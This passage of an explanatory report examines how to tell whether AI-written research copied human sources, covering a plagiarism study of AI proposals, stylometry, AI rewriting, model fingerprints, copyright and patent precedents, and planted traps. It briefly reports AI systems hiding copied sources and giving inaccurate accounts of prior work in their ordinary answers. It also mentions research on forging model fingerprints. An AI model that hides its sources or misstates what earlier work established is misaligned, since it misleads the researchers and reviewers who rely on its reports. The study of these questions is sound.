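If the models recognised a source they had found as reliably as one they had been given, the searches must have found the right paper for only about 58% and 77% of the proposals. The searches therefore missed the source in between a quarter and two fifths of cases, while the models misjudged the match in about a tenth, so finding the source was the main difficulty.

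Two existing services did even worse. Gupta and Pruthi tested only 36 of the proposals on each, because they had to submit them by hand. Turnitin, which universities use to compare student work with earlier texts, caught none. OpenScholar, a language model that searches 45 million papers by embeddings and keywords, also caught none, although its developers had not designed it to detect plagiarism. With only 36 proposals tested, the true detection rate of either service could still be as high as about 8%.

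All 480 proposals were copies, so the test could not measure false positives. A program that called every pair of documents substantially similar would have scored 100% when given the source. Gupta and Pruthi also consider the test easier than real cases, because each proposal copied a single paper, whereas a research system may mix several and add something of its own. The sources were also easy to find, since the proposal system had already retrieved them all with the same search engine. The test was harder than real cases in one respect, because GPT-4o was instructed to hide its sources, which a research system does not normally try to do.

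These results come from 2024 models and a simple search. The best search program at PAN 2026 found more of the sources, but it searched a much smaller collection.

### Were the experts too suspicious?

Four anonymous reviewers scored the paper between 2 and 4.5 out of 5 in early 2025. The area chair, who summarised their opinions, suggested accepting it for *Findings*, a companion publication for papers that the main conference does not take. The main conference accepted it instead, and Gupta and Pruthi received an Outstanding Paper award.

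The most damaging objection was that the experts never examined human-written papers. Researchers often build on each other's methods, and some forget to cite them. If experts who presume plagiarism would also accuse a fifth of human proposals, the 24% rate for AI proposals would be little evidence that AI plagiarizes more than people do.

Gupta and Pruthi responded with a substitute, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out any complaints about plagiarism from the original peer reviews of 990 human-written papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The share of papers with a complaint equivalent to a 4 or 5 ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% by conference and was 3.3% overall, or about 33 papers.

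The comparison is weak, because nobody had told those reviewers to presume plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts who do not look for copying tend to miss it, and they say this happened when other researchers assessed the same AI systems. The conference reviewers may have missed many human cases for the same reason. Also, nobody asked the source authors about the complaints in the reviews. Gupta and Pruthi add that their finding would matter even if people copied equally often, because AI makes copying much easier and could overwhelm reviewers with submissions. That is a reasonable concern about peer review, but it does not help anyone judge a particular AI output.

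Two reviewers worried that the instruction had biased the experts. Gupta and Pruthi compared it to debugging, where a programmer who assumes that a program contains bugs will find more of them and can then confirm each one objectively. The analogy holds for the search but less well for the confirmation, because anyone can run a program and watch it fail, while deciding whether a proposal has borrowed a "significant portion" of its method takes judgement.

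A reviewer also pointed out that the people confirming the accusations were the supposed victims, who might like to think that others had copied them. The replies suggest otherwise, since the source authors lowered ten of the 18 scores and so were usually more cautious than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi reasoned that nobody knows a paper better than its authors and that outside specialists for every topic would have cost too much.

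The study's first author was one of the 13 experts. Before the main evaluation, he had examined ten of the example documents and given six of them a score of 4 or higher. The other experts gave such scores to 18 of the remaining 40. The difference between his rate (60%) and theirs (45%) could be due to chance or to the choice of documents. It would still have been better to leave the scoring to people with no stake in the result.

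Each of the 36 new proposals was scored by only one expert, and a second might have scored them differently. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts judged 50 AI-written research questions and agreed on only 60% of them, though they were judging how obvious the questions were, which is vaguer than matching a method to a paper. Gupta and Pruthi conceded that more evaluators would have been better, but expected them to find more sources, which would make 24% a lower bound. A second expert could have found missed sources, but might also have dismissed some of the accusations, as the source authors did.

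The results may also not apply to other fields or systems, because all the new proposals were about natural language processing and 40 of the 50 documents came from one system. The experts chose which three of their five proposals to evaluate, and may have favoured those that looked familiar. The 95% confidence interval around the 24% is about 14% to 37%, which accounts only for the sampling error from using 50 documents.

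One reviewer noted that a system that reads papers before writing will naturally produce something similar to them. Gupta and Pruthi replied that nearly all systems of this kind read papers first, and that the model had instructions not to copy or build on what it read. An investigator can use the list of fetched papers to check whether the model had access to the source.

A better study would mix human and AI documents and not tell the experts which was which. *IdeaTaste* (2026) did this to compare the quality of research ideas. Models wrote half the documents, and the other half were drawn from real 2026 papers. The reviewers scored the ideas but did not look for sources. The documents may need rewriting to hide their origin, because experts might otherwise recognize the AI ones and be more suspicious of them. In a test that Gupta and Pruthi ran for their reviewers, a classifier distinguished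 Claude's titles and abstracts from human ones 98.6% of the time.

### Newer models

The closest studies from 2026 do not repeat Gupta and Pruthi's experiment. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) builds on their findings, but it takes its expert evaluation from Si and colleagues, who had experts rate novelty instead of searching for sources. The 24% figure therefore still describes systems from 2024. Newer models could do better or worse, because they know more of the literature and can reword it more skilfully, but they also find more results that are really new.

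There is better evidence on whether current models can judge a match. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gave models research questions along with papers that had already answered them. The models recognised the questions as studied in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers. The low end of this range is close to the 2024 models' 89%, but the tasks differ, since seeing that a paper answers a question is easier than recognising a disguised method.

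The models did much worse at reporting that a question was new. Zyskind took 40 open questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models tended to make open questions sound partly studied and to exaggerate what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps.

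An investigator who asks a chatbot whether a proposal has been done before could therefore get a list of invalid precedents. Zyskind found that models recognise most of their own exaggerations if they check each cited paper's full text separately. Building Astra's answers from these checks and its explicit judgement raised its rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%.

Models can also overrate novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, models consistently gave high novelty scores to research questions that other models had written. Experts thought that many of these questions merely imitated the form of a research gap, and agreement between a human and a model fell as low as 22%. A model may be too generous when it rates a proposal without its possible sources, and too harsh when it summarises related papers.

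## What writing style can and cannot show

Claim charts and expert searches compare the content of texts. Stylometry instead measures habits of phrasing, ignoring content as far as possible. These habits can reveal who wrote a text, so investigators may be tempted to use stylometry on an AI output of doubtful origin.

### Why small words reveal an author

The classic case of disputed authorship is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton credit him with twelve essays that lists attributed to Madison credit to Madison. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

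Some obvious measures were useless, such as average sentence length, which was 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Content words such as "war" were risky, because any writer uses "war" more often when discussing armies than when discussing elections. *Function words*, such as "by", "to", "an" and "upon", hold sentences together on almost any subject, so a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate. Some of these rates also differ between writers. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

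Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". At Hamilton's rate, an essay of that length would contain six uses on average, and if they fell at random, the chance of none would be e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. At Madison's rate, the average would be a third of a use, and the chance of none would be 72%. The word's absence is therefore about 290 times more probable if Madison wrote the essay than if Hamilton did. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence of 30 words in this way, with a more cautious formula that lets a writer's rate vary from one essay to the next.

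The evidence favoured Madison as the author of all twelve essays. It was weakest for No. 55, where the odds were 80 to 1 in his favour after corrections for the method's known biases. To the researchers' surprise, the most common function words were better evidence of authorship than the rarer telltale words they had looked for.

It is safer to trust which author the odds favor than their exact size. For one essay of known authorship, replacing the cautious formula with the simpler one changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. Mosteller and Wallace also warned that no formula accounts for what they called outrageous events, such as Madison heavily rewriting a draft by Hamilton.

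Later researchers have mostly agreed with them. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) compared a statistical model of function words with embeddings from several language models. The function words separated Hamilton's known essays cleanly from Madison's and attributed all the disputed ones to Madison. With embeddings from a GPT model, the two men's essays overlapped, and three of the disputed essays fell in the overlap. Embeddings mainly record meaning, and both men were defending the same constitution.

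*Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) reaches a different result for two essays. Its program grouped all 85 essays by 70 function words, without using any information about who wrote them, and placed Nos. 55 and 62 with 43 of Hamilton's. Leaving out the known authors gives the program less evidence, but No. 55 was also the weakest case in 1963.

### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace's calculations were laborious. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler measure, *Delta*, which many stylometrists still use. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, define it as

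Δ = (1/*n*) × sum over *n* words of | *z*(disputed text) − *z*(candidate) |

Each *z* measures how many standard deviations a word's rate in a text is above or below its average rate in the whole collection. The standard deviation measures how much the rate varies between texts. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author.

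Burrows used the 150 most common words in the verse of 25 English poets, according to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*. This invented example uses only three words to show the arithmetic. Rates are per thousand words, with *z* in brackets.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (1.0) | 68 (0.8) | 62 (0.2) |
| by | 8 | 2 | 11 (1.5) | 6 (−1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
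| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 (−1.0) | 3 (1.5) | 0.7 (−0.8) |

For Author A the differences in *z* are 0.2, 2.5 and 2.5, so Delta is 5.2/3, or 1.73. For Author B they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so Delta is 1.5/3, or 0.50, and B is the better match.

The result depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, the differences in rate add up to 9.5 for A and 9.2 for B, almost a tie, because "the" is so common that its differences outweigh those of the other two words.

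### Choosing an author or verifying one

One candidate always has the smallest Delta, so the method always picks someone, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. This is acceptable in *attribution*, where the investigator knows that the author is on the list, as in the Federalist dispute. In *verification*, the investigator asks whether one particular person wrote the text, rather than anyone else in the world.

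Koppel and Winter's *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* proposed what is now called the *impostors method* for handling this open set. The investigator collects texts in the same genre and on similar subjects by people who could not have written the disputed text, the impostors. A program then picks a random part of the style measurements, such as half of the words, and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing or to an impostor's. It repeats this many times with a new random selection each time. The score is the share of rounds in which the candidate's writing is closer. If it is closer only because of a few chance resemblances, it will not be closer in rounds that leave those words out.

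*Authorship verification with the package stylo* (Eder, 2018) demonstrates the method on *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel that J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. Rowling scores 1, C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien score 0, and the thriller writer Harlan Coben scores 0.34. To interpret a score like Coben's, Eder runs the method on texts of known authorship and finds the range of scores in which it often errs. For a set of novels from the American South, this range was 0.43 to 0.55, and a score inside it should be treated as inconclusive.

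In *Bootstrap Distance Imposters*, Nagy also records the margin by which the candidate wins or loses each round. If the margins centre on zero, the text resembles the candidate and the impostors equally little, as expected if someone outside the collection wrote it. If they are mostly negative, one of the impostors fits better. Nagy warns against reading the scores as probabilities, since their reliability depends on text length and on how well the impostors match the texts.

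Nagy's version rarely reports a false match, but it misses many true ones. On a set of English horror novels all written in the manner of H. P. Lovecraft, every match it reported was correct, but it found fewer than one in ten of the true matches because a strong shared style hides the authors' individual styles.

### How accurate the methods are now

PAN ran a long series of authorship verification contests, but in 2024 it replaced them with contests to distinguish AI text from human text. The 2026 contests, announced by Bevendorff and colleagues, also asked participants whether a human or a model had written the reasoning behind an answer. Results on the older PAN data are still useful for comparison. One setting of Nagy's program gave no verdict on 149 of 1,000 pairs of English fan fiction from the 2021 contest, and it was correct for 98% of the pairs it judged to be by the same author.

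Newer tests are broader, and models do worse on them. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 authors in ten languages and tested 47 neural models on them without further training. In the attribution test, a model received one document and had to find another by the same author among 21,808 documents. The best model ranked a document by the same author in its top five results in only 26% of cases.

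Verification looked much better. The best model had an *equal error rate* of 7.6%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejected the same share of same-author pairs. The two results are compatible, because a program that wrongly accepts 7.6% of 21,808 documents returns about 1,650 wrong matches for every query. Many of the different-author pairs were probably also easy to reject, since they came from one pool of ten languages and nine genres.

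Short texts are the hardest. The table gives the best result any model reached at each text length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Length of text | Same author found in first five results | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 19% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 22% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 44% | 6.0% |
| More than 500 | 54% | 4.8% |

A short text contains too few function words to estimate their rates. If a writer used "upon" as often as Hamilton did, a 200-word abstract would contain it 0.6 times on average, so its absence would mean little.

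Genre matters at least as much. The best model identified the author of a research paper 84% of the time and the author of a film or book review 9% of the time. Huang and colleagues caution that genre, language and length vary together in their collection, so genre may not be the only cause of this difference.

In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) separated the causes better by collecting stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people on one German fan fiction site. They trained Gemma, an open Google language model with 31 billion parameters, to judge whether two texts had the same author. The scores below are F1 scores. Half the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67.

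Gemma scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. When it was trained only on stories or only on forum posts, its score on reviews fell by about 0.2, to barely above that of the program that always answers yes. Training on a mixture of genres recovered much of the loss. When the researchers measured over 4,000 features of style in each author's work, the results grouped mainly by genre rather than by author.

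Style also changes with age. Gemma scored 0.90 on pairs of reviews written within a year of each other, but 0.69 on pairs written nine to ten years apart, which is again close to the score for always saying yes. The decline was smaller for stories and forum posts, about 0.08.

Language models do not always outperform simpler programs. On an English test that paired tweets with other tweets or with news articles, Gemma did best, scoring 0.90 on the tweet pairs, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier method. But its lead over simpler programs disappeared when Kiefer and colleagues set every German text to 500 words and cut the training data to 3,640 examples. An investigator with little writing by the suspected author faces conditions like those in the German test.

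### What survives when a model rewrites a text

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a person's style remains after an AI assistant has rewritten a text. They used personal blogs, emails by employees of the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles, all written before generative AI. For each set, they trained two programs to recognise the authors from their original writing: one that counts words and short strings of letters, and LUAR, a neural network built for authorship work.

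The researchers then had a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, rewrite new texts by the same authors for clarity and professionalism. The table shows how often each program named the right author before and after the rewriting.

| Texts | Guessing | LUAR, before → after | Word counts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
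| Emails, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% |
| News, 25 authors | 4% | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

LUAR, a model that identifies authors by their style, lost most of its ability on blogs and emails after an AI assistant rewrote them. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini Flash led to similar losses, so the small model was not the cause. Correcting only grammar and spelling caused much smaller losses. For example, the word-count method lost 5 points on the blogs. Even when asked to preserve the author's voice, the assistant removed most of what LUAR relies on.

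In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once it had eight of their original posts, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off near 50%, even with more text.

The apparent exception for news articles shows a weakness in the measurement. Each Reuters journalist covered one beat, so a program can name the right journalist from the subject alone. A version of the test that used only function words got much worse on the news articles too. Subject matter probably also explains why word counts hold up better than LUAR on the blogs and emails, since an assistant keeps many of the subject's words. Some of the emails also contained the sender's name. After the researchers removed signatures and quoted messages, word counts recognised the original emails 85% of the time instead of 94%.

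The figures come from tests with a known list of 20 to 50 authors and a single pass of rewriting. Recognising an author among thousands would be harder, both before and after rewriting. However, both programs were trained only on original texts, and one also trained on rewritten texts might do better.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether a program could match personal narratives rewritten by AI, on average 244 words long, to their originals by style. GPT-5.4's rewrites kept the most of the original style, followed by Claude's and then Gemini's. It is less clear whether everyday use of AI has already made authorship analysis less reliable. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in performance for texts from 2023 to 2025, but they did not know which writers had used AI, and fan fiction writers may be unusually reluctant to use it.

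### The phrasing and the idea

In these experiments, a model edited text that a person had written, so its input included the original wording. In a disputed AI output, a model has usually written every sentence itself, so any trace of the source's style should be even weaker.

If a model describes in its own words an engineer's method of measuring pipe pressure at night, even a perfect stylometric program would identify only the model as the writer. It would give the same result if the method came from a different engineer or if the model had worked it out unaided. Because the result is equally probable in every case, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's opinion about whether the model got the method from that engineer.

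A program may still link the output to the engineer, but an investigator should be suspicious of such a match because the program may have recognised the subject rather than the style. This may have happened in the Reuters result. Scientists also tend to keep to their subjects, which could help to explain why *AuthBench* found research papers so easy. Even if the idea did come from the engineer, the evidence is the shared content, which an investigator can identify exactly by comparing passages, formulas and citations.

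Style can help identify a source only when some of the source's wording survives in the text. Mosteller and Wallace got an unusually mixed result for Federalist No. 20, one of three essays that Hamilton and Madison may have written together. Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed much of the essay from Sir William Temple, a seventeenth-century diplomat, or from another writer. Mosteller and Wallace wondered whether Temple's words had weakened the evidence of authorship, but the essay's short length could also explain the result.

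An AI output that copies whole paragraphs could contain a similar break in style. Finding one would be useful if the source is missing from every searchable collection, since PAN's style-change task requires only the text. But a break does not identify the source, and it could instead mark where a human editor took over.

### Where style does help

Writing style can show which model wrote a text. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy in 2025, and that the stylistic signal survived simple paraphrasing, translation and summarising. For computer code, Bisztray and colleagues told five models apart with 95.4% accuracy, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026).

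An investigator who knows which model produced a text can work out which company may hold the logs and training data, and whether the suspected source appeared before the model's training ended. Identifying the model can also contradict a person's claim to have written the text unaided.

But these tests covered only five models. A classifier trained on them will assign a text from a sixth model to one of the five, just as Delta always picks a candidate. An investigator should therefore use something like the impostors method, with other models as the impostors. The label can also result from deliberate deception. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* studies whether someone can rewrite a text so that a classifier attributes it to a model of their choice.

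A similar test may show that a developer trained one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), because the student can pick up the teacher's turns of phrase along with its answers. The investigator would compare texts from the suspected student, the suspected teacher and unrelated models, and check whether the student's style is consistently closer to the teacher's than to the others'. If the student was built from an existing model, the comparison should include that model too, because a resemblance that existed before the extra training is not evidence that the training used the teacher's outputs.

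The method can be checked on a known case. DeepSeek openly trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its own R1 model, so the test should place that version closer to R1 than the original Llama is. In a disputed case, a resemblance could have an innocent explanation, because the web now contains a lot of AI text and a developer may have collected the teacher model's writing unintentionally. A positive result would be evidence about the student model's training as a whole, but it could not show that a particular idea passed from one model to the other.

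A model can also copy a writer's style. If a user asks for an essay in the manner of a living columnist, the investigator can run an authorship verification with the columnist as the candidate and similar columnists as impostors. As a control, the same model should write about the same subject without being asked to imitate anyone. If only the imitation passes as the columnist's work, the model has probably had access to a good deal of the columnist's prose, from its training data or from the prompt. The opinions in the essay may still come from somewhere else.

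### A withdrawn attribution

Imitation also caused an error in one of the best-known attributions in literary scholarship. In 1612 Thomas Thorpe, the publisher of Shakespeare's sonnets, printed a poem called *A Funeral Elegy* by "W. S.". Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar, argued in a 1989 book that there was a possibility, perhaps a strong one, that Shakespeare had written it. The claim became widely known in 1996. Many readers thought the verse too dull for Shakespeare, but the other authors critics first proposed were no more convincing.

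Elliott and Valenza (2001) recount in *Smoking Guns and Silver Bullets* that three critics were by then arguing that the playwright John Ford wrote the poem. One of them, Gilles Monsarrat, published his evidence in 2002. In *An elegy to the error*, Foster (2002) conceded that the poem looked like Ford's work and that his own preferred methods also linked it more strongly to Ford than to Shakespeare.

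Foster had noticed the resemblance years earlier, but explained it by calling Ford the most ardent imitator of W. S. He ruled Ford out as the author because Ford knew the dead man's family and, Foster thought, would not have deceived them in a first-person funeral poem.

Foster's search was also too narrow. Kathman (2002), who defends Foster's work, explains in *Don Foster and the Funeral Elegy, 2002* that Foster examined every poem by someone with the initials W. S. and studied in detail every English funeral elegy from 1610 to 1613. Ford has different initials, and his funeral poems date from 1606, 1616, 1625 and 1638. Foster's 1996 database of rare words also contained too little of Ford's writing. When he later expanded it to cover nearly all the plays and poetry of the period, the elegy shared more rare words with Ford than with Shakespeare.

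Measuring shared vocabulary worked once the right author was in the database. Until then it favoured Shakespeare, the closest of the writers Foster had considered. A researcher who compares an AI output only with her own paper and a few others can make the same mistake, because the closest text in a small set may not be the source.

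## Telling copying from independent invention

Foster's method failed because the true author was missing from his comparison. But even if a collection contains every possible source, the closest match may not be the actual source, because two people sometimes have the same idea independently.

### How separate people reach the same idea

In 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that described natural selection, a theory Darwin had worked on for twenty years but not published. Neither man had copied the other. Both had read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food supply, and both later credited it with giving them the idea. Darwin's friends could show that he had reached the theory on his own, and they presented Wallace's essay alongside extracts from Darwin's 1844 account of the theory and his 1857 letter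 summarising it to the American botanist Asa Gray.

The sociologist Robert Merton regarded independent discovery of the same thing as normal. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that if the first discoverer had not made a discovery, someone else usually would have sooner or later. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two independent scientists or groups, 51 involved three, and 34 involved between four and nine. Merton suspected that many apparently single discoveries were also multiple, since scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes the result.

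Merton and Barber collected only discoveries that several people had made, so their figures do not measure how likely a coincidence is in a particular case. Language models probably make coincidences more common, because competing models learn from much the same literature and thousands of people may put the same question to the same model.

An investigator can check for a common source by looking for the shared material in earlier work. Suppose an AI proposal on leaking pipes shares five features with an engineer's paper, and an older textbook contains three of them. Only the other two are evidence of a link to the paper.

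It is harder to judge whether a shared feature was the obvious next step. Patent examiners ask what a skilled person would have done, and the answer can be turned into a rough *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the match if the model copied the paper divided by its probability if the model did not. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers with the same problem would measure the pressure at night. If a copier always keeps that feature, the ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. If only one engineer in 100 would have made the same choice, the ratio is 100.

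### Access and similarity in copyright cases

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, so taking only a method does not infringe copyright. Judges in copyright cases must still decide whether the defendant copied at all, usually without a witness, so their reasoning is useful for deciding the same about AI outputs.

Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" by some magic wrote the same poem, that person would be an author too. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a case against the songwriter Cole Porter, an appeals court explained that a plaintiff can prove copying with circumstantial evidence by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. No amount of access is enough if the works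 have no similarities, and if there is no evidence of access, the similarity must be striking enough to rule out independent creation.

*Selle v. Gibb* (1984) shows how much evidence this second route requires. Ronald Selle, a musician, claimed that the Bee Gees had copied "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song. He had performed it two or three times in the Chicago area and sent it to 11 music companies; eight returned it and three never replied. A music professor testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and the jury sided with Selle. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court upheld his decision. Selle could only speculate that the Bee Gees had heard his song, and his expert had not ruled out a common source. The Bee Gees also had a tape of the session in which they worked the song out, a record comparable to an AI agent's log.

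Copying can be unconscious. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a judge found that George Harrison had taken "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" without realising it. Both songs used two short musical phrases that many songs might contain, but repeated them in the same unusual pattern. A language model is in a similar position, because it keeps no record of where it learned an idea.

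Courts used to accept weaker similarity as proof of copying when there was strong evidence of access. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states abandoned that rule, partly because almost anyone can now reach almost any work online. The same reasoning applies to models trained on much of the web. Every large model has almost certainly had access to a famous paper, so access is weak evidence that a particular output came from that paper, and the case for copying has to rest on similarity. If the suspected source was private, the main thing to prove is that the model had access to it.

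### Conception and communication in patent cases

Since 2013, the United States has granted patents to the first inventor to file an application, even if someone else thought of the invention earlier. The exception is when the filer took the invention from another person. An inventor who claims this happened can ask the patent office for a *derivation proceeding*. They must prove that they had a complete idea of the invention, which lawyers call *conception*, and that they communicated it to the other party before that party filed.

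In August 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided *Global Health Solutions v. Selner*, its first appeal from a derivation proceeding. Marc Selner had applied for a patent on a wound ointment on August 4, 2017, and Global Health Solutions applied for the same invention four days later. The company showed that its inventor, Bradley Burnam, had emailed the idea to Selner in February 2014. But Selner's emails from a few hours earlier that day showed that he already had it.

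The patent office's board ruled for Selner because he had conceived the invention first. The appeals court upheld the decision but corrected the reasoning, since under current law it does not matter who was first. Selner only had to show that he had conceived the invention independently, which he did by proving that he had conceived it before Burnam's email arrived.

An AI dispute could depend on similar records. Dated drafts prove that the accuser had the idea, and a transcript proves that they gave it to the model. The developer can reply as Selner did, by showing that the model could produce the idea before it was exposed to the accuser's work. A developer that has kept an older version of the model, trained on data from before the drafts existed, can give it the same problem. If the older version finds the same method, the model did not need the drafts. If it fails, the result is inconclusive,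 because the newer model may just be better at mathematics.

### Details that are hard to explain by chance

The similarities that matter least to the work are often the best evidence of copying. Good engineers tend to arrive at the same good methods independently, but they have no reason to make the same mistake or the same pointless choice.

In the 1820s the mathematician Charles Babbage compared published tables of logarithms and found that the same errors recurred in many of them. A table printed in China contained six errors from a table that the Dutch publisher Adriaan Vlacq had issued in 1628. Correct logarithms are the same in every table, so only the shared errors could show that the Chinese table derived from Vlacq's.

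The next table applies this to the engineer's paper on pipes. All the probabilities are invented, and the ratios again assume that a copier keeps every feature.

| Feature shared by the paper and the AI proposal | Chance of the feature in independent work | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measures pressure at night | 80 in 100 | 1.25 |
| Subtracts a predicted drop in pressure | 50 in 100 | 2 |
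| Reads the sensors every 17 minutes | 1 in 200 | 200 |
| Counts one type of valve twice, by mistake | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the features are independent of each other, the investigator can multiply their ratios. The first two features, which contain the whole idea, have a combined ratio of 2.5. The last two, the mistake and the interval, contribute nothing to the method but have a combined ratio of 200,000. A copier might change the interval half the time, which would halve that feature's ratio, but the mistake and the interval would still be far stronger evidence of copying than the idea.

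The features two texts share are often not independent. If a sensor manufacturer sets its devices to 17 minutes by default, everyone who keeps the default will use that interval, and a mistake in the manufacturer's manual could appear in every paper that relies on it. Shared errors show that two texts are related, but they may be related through a common source, like two logarithm tables that both copied Vlacq's. The investigator has to check whether the shared feature appears in anything older than the suspected source.

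Models also make some choices out of habit. Like programmers, they often choose 42 as the starting number for a random process, so that number doesn't identify a source. To estimate how often a detail arises without the source, an investigator can give the same problem many times to models that cannot have seen the source. If the 17-minute interval never appears in 300 attempts, its frequency is probably below 1%, because a more common detail would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing.

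The absence of shared mistakes is weaker evidence of independent invention than their presence is of copying, because a model that rewrites a method may correct its errors or replace an unusual interval with a round one.

### Planted entries and planted text

Some publishers plant false entries in their work so that they can detect copying. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, put invented listings in its directory. When the publisher Feist issued a larger directory with 46,878 listings, 1,309 of them were identical to Rural's, including four of the invented ones. These four proved that Feist had copied from Rural, and the US Supreme Court accepted this in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). But it ruled that Feist had not infringed copyright, which does not cover an alphabetical list of names and numbers.

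A planted entry can also spread without direct copying. In the 1930s a map company put a fictitious place, Agloe, on its map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, the first company suspected copying. Rand McNally replied that there was an Agloe General Store at the spot, whose owner had taken the name from the first map. Rand McNally's entry still derived from the planted one, but indirectly, through the store.

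Researchers can plant text to find out whether a developer trained a model on a document. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues inserted sentences containing random numbers into training data and then measured how strongly the model preferred the planted number to the alternatives. They defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

Suppose the planted sentence contains a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities. If the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than any other, its rank is 1 and the exposure is 29.9. If the number ranks only millionth, the exposure is still 10. For a model that has never seen the number, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of 10 or more is about 1 in 1,000. A planted number has a great advantage over ordinary details because the investigator chose it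 at random and so knows the probability of a coincidence.

Some AI test makers use a simpler version. They add a long random identifier to every file so that developers can leave those files out of training. A model that can reproduce the identifier has probably trained on the files or on another page that quotes it, but, as with Agloe, the identifier alone doesn't show which source the model used.

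A single planted sentence usually leaves too faint a trace to detect in a large model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues inserted invented sentences, or traps, into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They could detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times. A developer who removes duplicate text might delete such traps without recognizing them.

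Planted text also shows only that a document was in the training data. A model can memorise a random number planted in a paper without using the paper's method, or use the method without retaining the number. An arbitrary choice within the method, such as a particular sensor interval, is better evidence that an output derives from the paper, because the model would have to reproduce it along with the idea.

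### The August dispute over ten results

These tests give fairly clear answers about OpenAI's ten mathematical results. For the sphere-packing proof, access is easy to infer because the paper by Miller and his collaborator had been public for ten years. Astra's training data probably contained it or a later work that repeated its argument, although only OpenAI can confirm this. The similarity is in a particular argument on which the whole proof depends, and any mathematician can compare the two texts.

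Astra could have worked out the argument without Miller's paper, but Miller's complaint about credit does not depend on whether it did. Mathematicians credit the first published proof even when they find the same one independently, and the publication date alone establishes who was first. OpenAI should therefore have cited the paper either way.

His claim of misconduct does depend on what people at the company knew. Howlett quotes him as saying that OpenAI deliberately disregarded earlier work and that the pattern looked "completely systematic" to him. Complaints about two of ten results are weak evidence of a systematic pattern. A model's failure to cite a paper does not show that the people who published its proof knew of that paper, though a company announcing a breakthrough should have had specialists search for earlier work.

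The second result concerned *soficity*, a property of mathematical groups. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it faithfully in a certain way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups are. Astra found one that is not. The key step in its proof combined ideas from the 2016 and 2019 papers, both co-written by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Thom summarised the proof for other mathematicians and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". He recognised the ideas supposedly copied from him, but also found something new in the proof. The result stunned Fournier-Facio until he studied it as closely as he would a human's work.

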